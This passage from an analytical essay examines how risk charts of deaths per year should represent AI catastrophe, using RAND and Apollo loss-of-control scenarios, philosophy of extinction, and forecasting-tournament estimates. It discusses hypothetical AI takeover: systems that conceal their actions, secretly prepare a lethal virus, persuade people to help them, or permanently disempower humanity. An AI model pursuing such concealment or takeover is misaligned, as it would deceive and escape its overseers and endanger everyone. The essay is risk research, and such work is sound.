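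Vermeer concludes that each route would be "immensely challenging" and that none could happen by accident. The team thought an AI would fail unless it had extinction as its objective, controlled the physical systems that create the threat, could both persuade people to help it and hide what it was doing, and could keep running without human maintenance. Vermeer considers it plausible that someone could build an AI that meets all four conditions, perhaps without meaning to.

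A disease that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) say in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that anyone arguing for extinction must explain why intervention, biological survival and adaptation would all fail. Many stories about AI stop once billions are dead, which puts a lump of probability near H on an F-N plot, but not at it.

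RAND's report also describes how a catastrophe that kills almost everyone could lead to extinction. The small surviving population would be more vulnerable to the next natural catastrophe, and several methods used together could cause extinction even if none could alone. The lump near H might therefore move to H once later deaths are counted, but a chart of immediate deaths would not show this.

RAND found that the existing nuclear arsenals would probably leave survivors, and Greenblatt guesses that a large nuclear exchange would kill less than a quarter of humanity. The most destructive arsenal people have built is thus more likely to produce a middle outcome than extinction. These estimates count against Levin's use of nuclear weapons to illustrate overkill. He writes that within a few decades of Hiroshima, humans could destroy city centres tens of thousands of times over, and that a superintelligence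 might likewise acquire far more power than it needed to kill everyone.

However, RAND's conclusion about accidents applies only to the three methods it studied, which don't include industrial growth that destroys the human habitat. Neither Greenblatt's argument nor Soares's requires the AI to want anyone dead. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) lists five routes to the death of all or almost all humans, including one in which nobody intends to kill. RAND's scenarios also mostly assume that an AI must cause extinction while the world still resists, but after a takeover it could pursue the survivors for centuries. RAND's results are therefore best read as evidence about attempts by AI systems that don't yet control the world.

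### Failed attempts

Those attempts are the most likely source of intermediate death tolls. Suppose an AI can start a lethal pandemic but can't run power stations without people. It might kill a billion people and then lose the electricity and maintenance it depends on. RAND expected the infrastructure behind today's AI to shut down in roughly this way. Levin considers only early defeat and extermination, and so omits the case where an AI does enormous harm and then fails.

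Greenblatt includes failed attempts in his estimate if they happen on the way to a successful takeover. He thinks failed attempts become more likely when there are many rogue systems, since one of them may benefit from mass deaths even if most wouldn't. Weaker systems also have more reason to kill, because they are less likely to win without killing. If capabilities grow gradually, systems that can kill millions should exist before systems that can kill everyone.

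Such failures would have to be much more common than extinction to remove the gap. Suppose the yearly chance of extinction from AI is 1 in 10,000, and failed attempts that kill at least 80 million people are equally frequent. The curve then stands at 2 in 10,000 at 80 million deaths and falls by half before it reaches H. On a chart with 5 centimetres per factor of ten, that is a drop of 1.5 centimetres, so the curve would still look like a shelf. To match the slope of 0.62 in Cirillo and Taleb's pandemic curve, the failures would have to be about 16 times as frequent as extinction.

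Sixteen disasters of that size for every extinction seem unlikely, because people would probably shut down the most dangerous systems after the first one or two. That would also reduce the chance of extinction. So even if failed takeover attempts caused many more deaths in the middle of the severity range than Levin allows, the AI curve could still be much flatter than the pandemic curve.

### Argument and evidence

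Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) states that there is no scientific way to determine the odds of AI killing off humanity. Still, some of the reasoning about the gap has evidence behind it. The catastrophes in Steinhardt's count all left most people alive, which shows that large disasters can stop partway. RAND's analysis gives physical reasons why killing the last survivors is much harder than killing the first billion. Both are reasons to doubt a sharp jump from few deaths to everyone dying, at least while people can still resist.

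The case for the gap rests almost entirely on argument. Its best evidence is about airliners, and even there the available figures don't confirm the pattern Levin describes. I think he is probably right that AI disasters would be less evenly spread across death tolls than epidemics, because an AI system that had won a complete victory could choose whether anyone lives, and a plague can't. But this supports a lump somewhere near H more than it supports 78% over 25%. The choice between those numbers depends mostly on whether AI systems would have a reason to spare people, and nobody has observed a system powerful enough to decide that.

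Whether an AI could survive without human help is easier to investigate. Engineers can test how long data centres, power stations and chip factories would keep running with only robots to operate them. As long as they would last only weeks or months, an AI that tried to kill everyone would probably destroy its own support before it succeeded, so the death toll would be more likely to fall in Levin's gap than at H.

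## Loss of control without mass death: what a count of deaths leaves out

An AI system could take power permanently without killing anyone. A plot of deaths can't show that outcome, because its horizontal axis starts at one death. Extinction does appear, at the right-hand edge, but the axis measures it only by the number of deaths. Many philosophers think extinction would be far worse than the same number of deaths in a world where humanity survived.

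### Twelve scenarios, priced in dollars

In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, published by the AI safety lab Apollo Research in November 2025, Stix and colleagues measured severity in dollars instead of deaths. They searched 130 works and found 40 scenarios that fit at least one of four published definitions of loss of control. Only 12 had outcomes concrete enough to estimate the economic cost.

The playbook places each scenario by severity, meaning how many people it affects and how badly, and by persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm. Both scores come from the estimated cost:

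$$\text{score} = 100 \times \frac{\log_{10}(\text{cost in dollars})}{\log_{10}(5.5 \times 10^{14})}$$

A cost of $1 scores 0. A cost of $550 trillion, slightly above their estimate for human extinction, scores 100.

The chart has three degrees of loss of control. A deviation does some harm but is easy to contain. It costs less than $1.4 billion (a score of 62), a threshold adapted from a US government assessment of national risks. Bounded loss of control causes great damage that people can eventually contain, perhaps at great cost. Strict loss of control is as severe and permanent as possible, and extinction is the main example. Eight of the 12 scenarios are bounded, four are strict and none is a deviation.

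The eight and the four are counts of scenarios, and the playbook doesn't give their likelihoods, so the counts can't show whether outcomes cluster at the extremes. Stix and colleagues also acknowledge that extinction is unusually easy to price, which may have helped those scenarios pass the filter.

Persistence was hard to price separately. The playbook uses the same dollar figure for both axes, so all 12 points lie on one diagonal line and the second axis adds no information.

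### Where three of them would fall on a plot of deaths

In one scenario, an email assistant gradually makes people anxious and distrustful. Stix and colleagues assume that one extra American adult in a hundred develops an anxiety disorder, which costs $6.3 billion a year in medical care and scores 66. Nobody dies, so the scenario is off the left edge of an F-N plot.

In another scenario, an AI system secretly prepares a lethal virus and releases it, and a vaccine takes months or years. The original text says only that "a significant number of people could die". Stix and colleagues assume that 25–35% of humanity, or 2 to 2.8 billion people, would die. They value each life at $50,000, which gives about $120 trillion and a score of 96. On an F-N chart 20 centimetres wide, the scenario would be about a centimetre to the left of H. It is one of the partial disasters that Levin thinks unlikely,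 though its death toll is an assumption made by Stix and colleagues.

The third is an argument by the philosopher Leonard Dung that AI will permanently disempower humanity, which he defines as any condition in which humanity can never again determine its own future. Dung thinks extinction is the most likely form of this, and the playbook treats his scenario as extinction, with a score of 100. The scenario belongs at H if humanity goes extinct, but off the left edge with the email assistant if people survive without power.

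Stix and colleagues exclude disempowerment itself because it is too uncertain for their method. But their upper boundary is an existential catastrophe, which they describe as the point where humanity loses control over its future "in an absolute sense". A permanent takeover that killed no one would fit that description. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, likewise defines existential risk to cover both extinction and an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential to thrive.

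### Counting the powerless among the dead

One way to include disempowerment in the plot is to define death more broadly. Greenblatt's definition does this to a limited extent. If an AI rewired everyone, without their consent, to approve of its rule, he would call that extinction. He wouldn't count people as dead if they chose such changes freely and with full information. He also leaves out fates other than death that are as bad or worse, although he thinks they are possible.

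Suppose the chance of a takeover is 1 in 10,000 a year. Greenblatt's 25% chance of extinction given a takeover then makes a step of 1 in 40,000 at H. If 3 of those 25 percentage points came from outcomes in which people were still alive but no longer themselves, counting only literal deaths would lower the step by 12%, or about 3 millimetres on a chart with 5 centimetres per factor of ten. Treating permanent disempowerment as being as bad as extinction would change the step much more. Every takeover, as Greenblatt defines it, leaves humans without power, so the step would rise to 1 in 10,000. That is four times the step for extinction alone, and 3 centimetres higher on the chart.

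Levin's 29% combines extinction with zoo-like outcomes. Nearly everyone dies in both, so the curve would look the same however the 29% was divided between them, but a reader who took the 29% as the chance of extinction would overstate that chance. A takeover that spared nearly everyone would go into his "under 1%" group, together with futures in which AI turns out well.

### Parfit's three outcomes

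If all 8 billion people died at once, nobody would come after them. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, asks how much this matters by comparing peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit thinks the difference between the two wars is "very much greater" than the difference between peace and the first war, though he says most people think the opposite.

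Parfit's reason is how long the future could be. The Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years, while civilisation is only a few thousand years old. If civilisation lasted that long and its whole history were compressed into a day, everything so far would take up a fraction of a second. If humanity died out, classical utilitarians would mourn the happiness that later people would have had. Parfit adds that people who care little about the sum of happiness could agree with him, because the greatest achievements in science, art and justice would probably also have come later.

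But the two groups might disagree about a bloodless takeover. A utilitarian would want to know how many people lived under the AI and how happy they were. Someone who cares about progress towards a just society might see little difference between human extinction and a future in which the AI keeps people comfortable but gives them no say in how they live.

Parfit's two wars, one killing 99% of people and the other killing everyone, would look like a single point on an F-N chart, and making the criterion line steeper hardly separates them. The limit for killing everyone is 1% lower than the limit for killing 99% with a slope of 1, and 2% lower with a slope of 2. Rendall cites an estimate that the war that kills everyone would be "something like a million times worse". The slope, α, would have to be about 1,375 to produce that factor on its own. Anyone who agrees with Parfit therefore has to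 give extinction a separate penalty, as Kent did when he counted future lives.

### Do other people agree with Parfit?

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, put a version of the comparison to several groups. They replaced the 99% war with an unspecified catastrophe that kills 80%, so that recovery would seem more plausible. Participants ranked the three outcomes, and most put no catastrophe first and extinction last. Those participants then said which difference was greater, the one between no catastrophe and 80% deaths or the one between 80% and 100%. The researchers described people who chose the second as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

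Some participants got one of four other versions of the question. In one the victims were zebras, and in another the catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them. In the third, participants read a reminder that humanity could have a long future if anyone survived. In the fourth, they read that survivors would have a very long future without war, crime or depression.

| Participants | Plain question | Zebras | Sterility | Reminder of the future | Wonderful future |
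|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,251 British adults | 23% | 44% | 47% | 50% | 77% |
| 855 American adults | 19% | 35% | 29% | 39% | 67% |
| 196 Oxford students | 37% | not asked | not asked | not asked | 77% |
| 71 people whose top cause is reducing existential risk | 86% | not asked | not asked | not asked | 95% |

The percentages are the shares who found extinction uniquely bad. Parfit was right that most people would disagree with him, even though the change from 99% to 80% made it easier to agree, because the first catastrophe now kills four times as many people as the remaining step to extinction, instead of 99 times as many. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the victims and neglect the long-term consequences unless prompted to think about them. The zebra results support this in both countries. The sterility results are weaker, because the difference from the plain question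 wasn't statistically significant in the American sample.

The reminder is harder to interpret. Its instruction to consider the long-term consequences, which it then spelled out, may have hinted at the expected answer. Even so, only half of the British participants and fewer of the Americans chose the second difference. The wonderful future changes what humanity stands to lose, so answers about it can't show what people think about losing the future they actually expect. In a separate American sample of 183, people on average expected the future to be about as good as the present.

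Later surveys suggest that people do care about more than the victims. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, gave Americans a list of reasons why extinction might be bad. The loss of all human progress, a duty to protect future generations and the pain of those who die were among the reasons they endorsed most strongly, though the list itself may have prompted some of these answers. Across three samples in the US and China, 66–70% of respondents called extinction within a century bad, and 21–27% called it neither good nor bad.

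None of these experiments supplies a number for the plot. Schubert and colleagues asked only which difference was greater, so someone who thinks the second is twice as large gives the same answer as someone who thinks it is a million times as large.

### Bad only for those who die

Some philosophers think the unweighted count is right to leave out future people. *What's wrong with human extinction?* (2017) applies contractualism, the view that an act is wrong if the people it affects could reasonably object to the principle behind it. The paper concludes that extinction can be wrong because existing people suffer, die or go through psychological trauma, but not because civilisation and millions of possible births are lost. Beard and Kaczmarek reply in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction* (2020) that contractualism needn't exclude people who might have lived. Following Parfit's later work,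 they argue that existence can be good for a person without being better for them than never existing, and that possible people's claims on us may differ from those of the living.

*Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition?* (Roberts, 2025) discusses a thought experiment by the philosopher Jonathan Glover, in which a pill makes everyone's life better but leaves them all infertile. The pill ends humanity without killing anyone, so this extinction would be off the left edge of an F-N plot. Jeff McMahan, whom Roberts is answering, thinks that extinction is the worst outcome that could practically happen, and that the pill makes things worse because of the happy people who will never live.

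Roberts agrees that possible people matter and that a happy life benefits the person who has it. But she argues that a loss counts against an outcome only if the person who suffers it exists in that outcome. A child's misery therefore counts against an outcome, but the happiness a child misses by never being born does not. McMahan thinks the two cases should be treated alike. On Roberts's view, extinction is neither better nor worse than survival, other things being equal, but killing 8 billion people would still be terrible because they exist and would lose their lives.

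If Roberts is right, the step at H needs no extra weight for future generations, but the plot still leaves out disempowerment. People living under an AI's permanent control would exist, as would their children, so any harm to them counts on her view as well as on Parfit's.

### Three ways to repair the plot

A second exceedance curve could show persistence, with years until people regain control on the horizontal axis. A pandemic that ends after three years and a takeover that never ends would then be far apart, and the first plot could still count deaths in the ordinary sense. But two separate curves don't show which events appear on both. A 1% chance of mass death and a 1% chance of permanent loss of control might come from the same events or from different ones. Plotting both quantities on one chart, as Apollo did, solves this only if someone can estimate persistence independently of severity.

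An analyst could also replace deaths with a broader measure of harm, which would put every outcome on one axis and still allow an expected loss to be calculated. But the result depends heavily on how the harms are weighted. In the earlier example, the 1-in-10,000 takeover has a 25% chance of killing everyone, which gives 200,000 expected deaths a year. Suppose that otherwise everyone survives but loses power. If disempowering someone counts as a tenth of a death, the expected loss is 260,000 death-equivalents a year, and the takeover without deaths adds a separate step at 800 million. If it counts as a full death, the expected loss is 800,000 and the two steps merge at H.

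Stix and colleagues mention scales that rate each person's loss of health from 0 to 1, or that measure wellbeing. Healthy captives would score close to 0 on the first. An AI that rewired people to be content might appear beneficial on the second. Measuring severity in money also has problems. Apollo's $543.5 trillion for extinction is the average of the world's total wealth and a $600 trillion estimate by the judge Richard Posner, who called it very conservative. The cost of 8 billion deaths would be about 135 times Apollo's estimate at the $9.2 million per life that American dam regulators cite. Criterion lines for dams are in deaths, so comparing them with the new curve would also require choosing an exchange rate.

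The simplest fix is to print a separately labelled category for irreversible outcomes beside the F-N curve. It could give one probability for extinction and another for permanent disempowerment with survivors, and state how many people survive. Readers could then judge for themselves how bad each outcome is. However, the category shares no scale with the rest of the plot, so it can't be included in a single expected loss, and the existing criterion line doesn't apply to disempowerment.

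Analysts also have to decide when a loss has become irreversible. Kasirzadeh describes a scenario in which many smaller AI-related disruptions weaken institutions until a modest shock causes a collapse with no recovery. An F-N curve would show these disruptions as separate events, each with few deaths or none, and analysts might not recognise the permanent loss until long after it had happened.

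## A forecasting tournament: drawing the curve from real estimates

Greenblatt's and Levin's figures are each one person's judgement, and neither includes a yearly chance. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute collected dated forecasts from 169 people for two sizes of disaster. Those forecasts are enough to draw the last part of the curve, from 800 million deaths to 8 billion.

### The tournament

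The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. Its participants were 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-range forecasts, mostly about politics and economics. *Artificial General Intelligence, Existential Risk, and Human Risk Perception* (Mandel, 2023) counts 32 AI specialists among the experts. Over four stages, the participants made forecasts, worked in teams, wrote out their reasons and tried to persuade one another.

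The organisers wanted to reward accuracy, but nobody can check a forecast about 2100 for decades. They used a substitute called reciprocal scoring, according to Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute. Each participant also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would answer, and the closest predictions scored best.

In the tournament, a catastrophe meant that more than 10% of the people alive would die within five years. Any fall in world population to below 5,000 counted as extinction. Participants estimated the probability of each by 2030, 2050 and 2100, and answered separate questions for different causes.

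The median superforecaster gave a 2.13% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 and a 0.38% chance of extinction from AI. The median AI expert gave 12% and 3%. For nuclear weapons, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk* reports that superforecasters gave a 4% chance of catastrophe and a 0.074% chance of extinction, while nuclear experts gave 8% and 0.55%. The expert groups were small, with about 30 people for AI and 13 for nuclear war.

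### From two forecasts to a curve

Each of the tournament's forecasts covers every death toll above its threshold, so it has the form of a point on an exceedance curve. But the forecasts don't fit on one curve perfectly, because a catastrophe has to kill within five years, while the extinction question has no such limit. An AI that slowly made the Earth uninhabitable could therefore cause extinction without causing a "catastrophe".

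The first step is to turn a probability for the whole period into one for each year. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, an analysis of the tournament's data, does this for the 78 years from 2023 to 2100. If P is the probability by 2100, the yearly probability is

$$r = 1 - (1 - P)^{1/78}$$

This assumes that the risk is the same every year. For the superforecasters' 2.13%, r is about 0.028%, or 1 in 3,600.

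The catastrophe point goes at 800 million deaths and the extinction point at 8 billion. They are a factor of ten apart, so the slope between them is the base-10 logarithm of the ratio of their heights.

| Cause and group | Catastrophe, per year | Extinction, per year | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, superforecasters | 1 in 3,600 | 1 in 20,500 | 0.75 |
| AI, AI experts | 1 in 610 | 1 in 2,600 | 0.62 |
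| Nuclear, superforecasters | 1 in 1,900 | 1 in 105,000 | 1.74 |
| Nuclear, nuclear experts | 1 in 940 | 1 in 14,000 | 1.18 |

On a chart with 5 centimetres per factor of ten, the superforecasters' AI curve falls by 3.8 centimetres between the two points, and their nuclear curve falls by 8.7. Each curve then drops to zero at H. The extinction point strictly belongs 5,000 deaths to the left of H, but that is only about five millionths of a millimetre on a chart 20 centimetres wide, so any probability that the participants gave to extinction appears as a step.

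The nuclear curves are steeper because many participants thought a nuclear war would leave survivors. It would probably hit the northern hemisphere hardest, and some people live on isolated Pacific islands or in the Arctic. The experts' median was twice the superforecasters' for nuclear catastrophe and seven times theirs for extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute suggests that the groups disagreed more about nuclear winter than about the chance of a war.

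About AI, some participants also pointed to people in remote places, while others thought an AI might make the whole planet uninhabitable.

### What a slope below 1 does to expected deaths

Multiplying each point's height by its death toll shows where on the curve the expected deaths are concentrated. On the superforecasters' AI curve, the product rises from about 220,000 deaths a year at the catastrophe point to 390,000 at the extinction point, because the death toll grows tenfold while the probability falls by a factor of less than six. On their nuclear curve, the product falls from 420,000 to 76,000.

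With a slope of α, each factor of ten in death toll contributes 10^(1−α) times as many expected deaths as the one before. This ratio is about 1.8 for the superforecasters' AI curve, 2.4 for the AI experts' curve and 0.2 for the superforecasters' nuclear curve. When the slope is below 1, the largest disasters contribute the most, and total expected deaths depend heavily on the curve near H.

Suppose the curve runs straight between the two points. By the superforecasters' estimates, extinction makes up 18% of AI catastrophes but 43% of the deaths expected from them. By the AI experts' estimates, it makes up 24% of AI catastrophes and about half of the expected deaths. By the superforecasters' estimates for nuclear war, extinction makes up only 2% of catastrophes and 9% of expected deaths.

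The superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe was almost twice as likely as an AI catastrophe. Yet the expected deaths from the two are nearly equal, at about 900,000 a year each, because the AI curve has the higher step.

These forecasts also conflict with an empty gap just below H. If every AI catastrophe killed everyone, the two probabilities would be equal and the slope would be zero. But roughly four-fifths of AI catastrophes leave survivors in the superforecasters' forecasts, and about three-quarters do in the experts'. In Levin's figures, by contrast, everyone or nearly everyone dies in 78% of the cases where at least 1% of people die.

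A narrower gap is still possible, because two points don't determine the curve between them. For example, every catastrophe with survivors might kill between 10% and 20% of people, leaving a gap between 20% and extinction. The straight line is a guess, and the share of expected deaths due to extinction depends on the curve's actual shape. With the superforecasters' two points, that share could be as low as 18%, if the other catastrophes kill almost everyone, or as high as 68%, if they kill barely 10%.

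### Ratios of medians

The AI experts' median estimates of 3% for extinction and 12% for catastrophe may come from different people, so we can't divide one by the other and conclude that AI experts expect a quarter of AI catastrophes to end in extinction.

In a hypothetical group of three forecasters, Anna gives 1% for catastrophe and 0.9% for extinction, so she thinks 90% of catastrophes would kill everyone. Ben gives 2% and 0.02%, so he thinks 1% would. Carla gives 12% and 0.3%, so she thinks 2.5% would. The median for catastrophe is Ben's 2%, and the median for extinction is Carla's 0.3%. Dividing the extinction median by the catastrophe median gives 15%, which is not close to what any of the three believes.

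The shares of catastrophes and the slopes above all depend on such ratios. Calculating the ratio for each forecaster and then taking the median would be better, but this requires the individual answers.

The slope depends heavily on which forecasters are asked. Hadshar reports separate medians for the top fifth of each group by reciprocal score. Among superforecasters, the medians were 1.82% for AI catastrophe and 0.088% for extinction, a slope of 1.3. Among AI experts, they were 3% and 0.24%, a slope of 1.1. Both slopes are above 1, so on these figures the largest disasters would no longer contribute the most expected deaths. But the subgroups had only 16 and five members, and skill at guessing other people's answers may have little to do with skill at forecasting extinction. The top superforecasters did well mainly by predicting other superforecasters, who are a small social group and often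 discuss forecasts with one another.

### The rate isn't constant

The participants' answers for 2030 and 2050 are inconsistent with the assumption of a constant yearly rate. The next table gives a separate AI rate for each period, calculated from the increase in the medians from one date to the next.

| Period | Superforecasters: catastrophe | Superforecasters: extinction | Slope | AI experts: catastrophe | AI experts: extinction | Slope |
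|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023–2030 | 1 in 80,000 | 1 in 8 million | 2.0 | 1 in 2,300 | 1 in 40,000 | 1.2 |
| 2031–2050 | 1 in 2,800 | 1 in 67,000 | 1.4 | 1 in 420 | 1 in 1,800 | 0.6 |
| 2051–2100 | 1 in 3,500 | 1 in 14,000 | 0.6 | 1 in 650 | 1 in 2,600 | 0.6 |

The superforecasters' yearly chance of extinction rises more than 500-fold between the first period and the last. Their curve also flattens, because a catastrophe is a hundred times as likely as extinction before 2030 but only four times as likely after 2050. One plausible reason is that an AI able to kill a tenth of humanity could exist well before one able to kill everyone.

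An average over 78 years doesn't show any of this. Readers need the first row to judge whether the risk next year is tolerable, and the last row if they are building a long-lived institution. A chart could show one curve per period, or at least state the period in its caption.

### What newer forecasts have changed

The institute now runs a regular survey of experts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel, which had 339 members from industry, academia and policy. In May and June 2026, the institute asked the panel again about an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity, this time under different assumptions about progress by 2030.

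According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gives 2% by 2100 if progress is slow and AI is only a capable assistant. If progress is rapid and AI matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical work, the median is 10%. For 2030, the figures are 0.08% and 1%.

Even the 10% is slightly below the 12% from AI experts in 2022. That doesn't show experts have become less worried, because the 2026 panel is larger and includes different people. The published results don't include a new figure for extinction. Taking a quarter of the 10% would give an extinction step of 2.5%, but that would treat a ratio of medians from one group as a conditional probability for another.

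Expectations about AI itself have risen. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares 2025 and 2026 forecasts of AI's effect on society by 2040, on a scale where 8 is comparable to electricity and 10 to the rise of humans. Experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. This matters for the step because, in a survey after the 2022 tournament, superforecasters' median probability of extinction by 2100 was 0.225% overall and 1% if human-level AI arrived by 2070. AI experts' medians were 2% and 6%.

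By 2025 the institute could also check some of the tournament's short-range forecasts. AI had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance, and AI experts 8.6%. Across four tests of AI progress, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and experts gave 24.6%.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* finds that the two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions with known answers, which also covered subjects such as climate technology and nuclear weapons. Participants' accuracy had almost no correlation with their views on extinction. The track record so far therefore gives little help in choosing between the lower step, at 0.38%, and the experts' higher one, at 3%.

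The 2026 survey also adds a point at the left of the chart. The median expert gives a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage, or about 4% a year if spread evenly. At 800 million deaths, the same experts' forecasts for 2050 imply about 0.04% a year with slow progress and 0.2% with rapid progress. The curve would fall by a factor of 20 to 100 over a ten-million-fold increase in deaths, a slope of only 0.2 to 0.3. Some of the events in the 62% might do $100 billion of damage without killing anyone, so counting only deaths would make the slope even shallower.

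This looks like the shelf that a lump at H produces, but the 2022 forecasts for nuclear war have a similar shelf and hardly any lump. Superforecasters gave a 4% chance that a nuclear weapon would kill more than 1,000 people by 2030, 0.5% for a nuclear catastrophe and 0.001% for extinction. That curve falls by a factor of 8 while deaths rise by nearly six factors of ten, and then by a factor of 500 over the last factor of ten. A long shelf shows only that large disasters are nearly as likely as small ones. Only the right-hand end of the chart shows how many people would survive the large ones.

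Shelves may also come partly from the way people answer. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the institute's research director, says that researchers don't know how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events. In a survey of the public connected with the tournament, asking for odds instead of percentages lowered estimates of extinction risk by about six orders of magnitude. Superforecasters are more used to small probabilities and may be less affected, but even a tenfold effect would move the step by more than the roughly eightfold difference between superforecasters and experts.

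### Ways to draw the step

The simplest method is to keep the ordinary F-N plot, draw the drop at H as a heavy vertical line and put a dot at its top. The drop's printed length is arbitrary, so the dot needs a label with the probability, the period and the source, such as "everyone dies: 1 in 20,500 a year, median of 88 superforecasters, 2022".

Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, draw a smooth curve through a staircase because each stair stands for a whole category of accidents. That suits the stairs to the left of H, but smoothing the last drop would show the chance that everyone dies as chances of smaller disasters.

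On logarithmic axes, the risk curves bend down towards a vertical line marking the maximum possible damage. A curve can approach that line gradually, as the nuclear forecasts nearly do, or reach it while still high above the bottom of the chart, as the AI forecasts do. Without a label, a reader may miss the difference.

A separate bar to the right of the plot is easier to notice. It can use the same vertical axis and leaves room for a second bar showing the chance of permanent disempowerment with survivors. But a logarithmic axis has no zero for a bar to start from, so the bar's length is as arbitrary as the length of the drop. A dot with a line through it to show the range of estimates avoids this problem. The caption has to explain that the curve already includes the probability shown by the dot, or readers may add the two together.

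Neither method separates the most severe outcomes. A disaster that kills 90% of people and leaves 800 million alive is less than a millimetre from extinction on a chart 20 centimetres wide.

Plotting the number of survivors on the horizontal axis would fix this. The axis would start at 8 billion on the left and fall by a factor of ten every 2 centimetres. At each point, the curve would show the probability that no more than that number of people survive. A disaster with 800 million survivors would be 2 centimetres from the left edge, and the tournament's threshold of 5,000 survivors would be more than 12 centimetres from that edge.

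The survivor axis has the opposite fault. It would squeeze every accident that dam regulators worry about into its left edge, since 10,000 deaths barely change the number of survivors. A logarithmic axis can't show zero survivors, so extinction would still need its own marked place after a break.

A chart can show both ends by using the ratio of dead to survivors on a logarithmic axis. On a chart of the same width, outcomes with 10% and 90% killed would be almost 2 centimetres apart, and both a disaster with 100 deaths and one with 100 survivors would fit. Few readers would know how to read this axis, though, and a criterion line would look odd. A line with a slope of 1 would fall steadily until about half of humanity was dead and then run almost level, because the death toll can at most double after that.

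The labelled drop, with a dot and range beside the plot, is probably enough for most purposes. A survivor axis is worth adding when there are estimates to plot on it, such as the chance that a refuge would save a few thousand people. The tournament provides only one point in that region.

### A belief about an event that can happen only once

Nobody can count human extinctions the way the Bureau of Reclamation could count dam failures, so the step at H shows how strongly someone believes that AI will kill everyone. Other numbers on the same axis may come from accident records.

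Kaplan and Garrick distinguish frequency, the result of repeated trials, from probability, a degree of confidence. In *The Words of Risk Analysis*, Kaplan (1997) recommends using probability for one-off ventures such as a mission to Mars. "Probability per year" would therefore be a more accurate label than "events per year" on a chart of AI risk.

Comparisons with other events don't supply a frequency either. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff considers several comparisons, including how often new species have driven others extinct and how often past inventions have been disastrous. The resulting estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2070 range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on which comparisons one uses and how one combines them.

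Kaplan and Garrick draw this kind of uncertainty as a family of curves. They imagine taking the same course of action many times and recording how often each level of damage occurs. This would produce a definite curve, but nobody knows which one, so they draw the possible curves and state their confidence in each. For example, they are 90% confident that the true curve doesn't exceed the 90th-percentile curve. Averaging the family gives the single curve that most charts show.

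The average can hide a great deal. Suppose one analyst is sure that, if the century could be run many times, AI would kill everyone in 10% of the runs. Another is 90% confident that the figure is only 0.1%, and 10% confident that it is 99.1%. Her average is

$$0.9 \times 0.001 + 0.1 \times 0.991 = 0.1$$

Both analysts would draw a step at 10%. But one group of the second analyst's curves has almost no step, and in another group extinction is almost certain. Her median is 0.1%, her 95th percentile is 99.1%, and she is certain that 10% is wrong.

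The difference affects decisions. Research that revealed which of the second analyst's two groups was right would be extremely valuable, while the first analyst has no such question to resolve. They would also disagree about taking a 10% risk twice. For the first analyst, the two ventures are independent and their combined risk is 19%. For the second, if a single unknown fact makes both ventures safe or both deadly, the combined risk is only about 10.2%, because surviving the first venture would be strong evidence that the second is safe.

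If each participant in the tournament counts as one possible curve, together they form a family of this kind. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* gives the spread of their yearly rates for extinction by AI. The 5th percentile is about 1 in 80 million, the median 1 in 7,800 and the 95th percentile 1 in 170. At 5 centimetres per factor of ten, the highest and lowest of these steps would be 28 centimetres apart, almost the height of an A4 page. Another seven participants answered exactly zero, which can't appear on the chart.

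The mean yearly rate is 0.12%, about nine times the median. Expected deaths depend on the mean, so a chart of medians understates them for anyone who weights every participant equally. But equal weighting gives outliers a lot of influence, and the highest answer, 3.19% a year, accounts for about a sixth of the mean. Showing the mean and several percentiles lets readers see how much of the step comes from a few very worried people.

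*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that after four months of discussion in the tournament, neither the specialists nor the superforecasters had materially changed the other side's views. This gives little support to Kaplan and Garrick's belief that two rational people with the same evidence would have to draw the same family of curves.

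The institute later brought together 22 people with even stronger opinions. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the worried group put the risk from AI by 2100 at 25% and the sceptics put it at 0.1%. The participants spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject and hardly converged. Giving the groups equal weight produces a step at about 12.5%, which neither group would accept.

The two groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The worried group put the chance at 40% and the sceptics at 30%, for a wider set of outcomes that included both extinction and the loss of at least half the population combined with a large fall in wellbeing. If the risk were constant, 30% over a thousand years would mean nearly 3% by 2100, about 30 times the sceptics' forecast for this century. The two forecasts don't cover exactly the same outcomes, but a gap that large suggests the sceptics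 mostly expect the danger to come later.

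## AI risk criteria: can a line judge a chance of extinction?

Forecasts provide a height for the step at H, but we need a limit to judge that height against. Dam regulators use a line on a chart as their limit. For AI, company policies and two American state laws name harms that developers should prevent, but they don't set a maximum probability for those harms.

### Thresholds without probabilities

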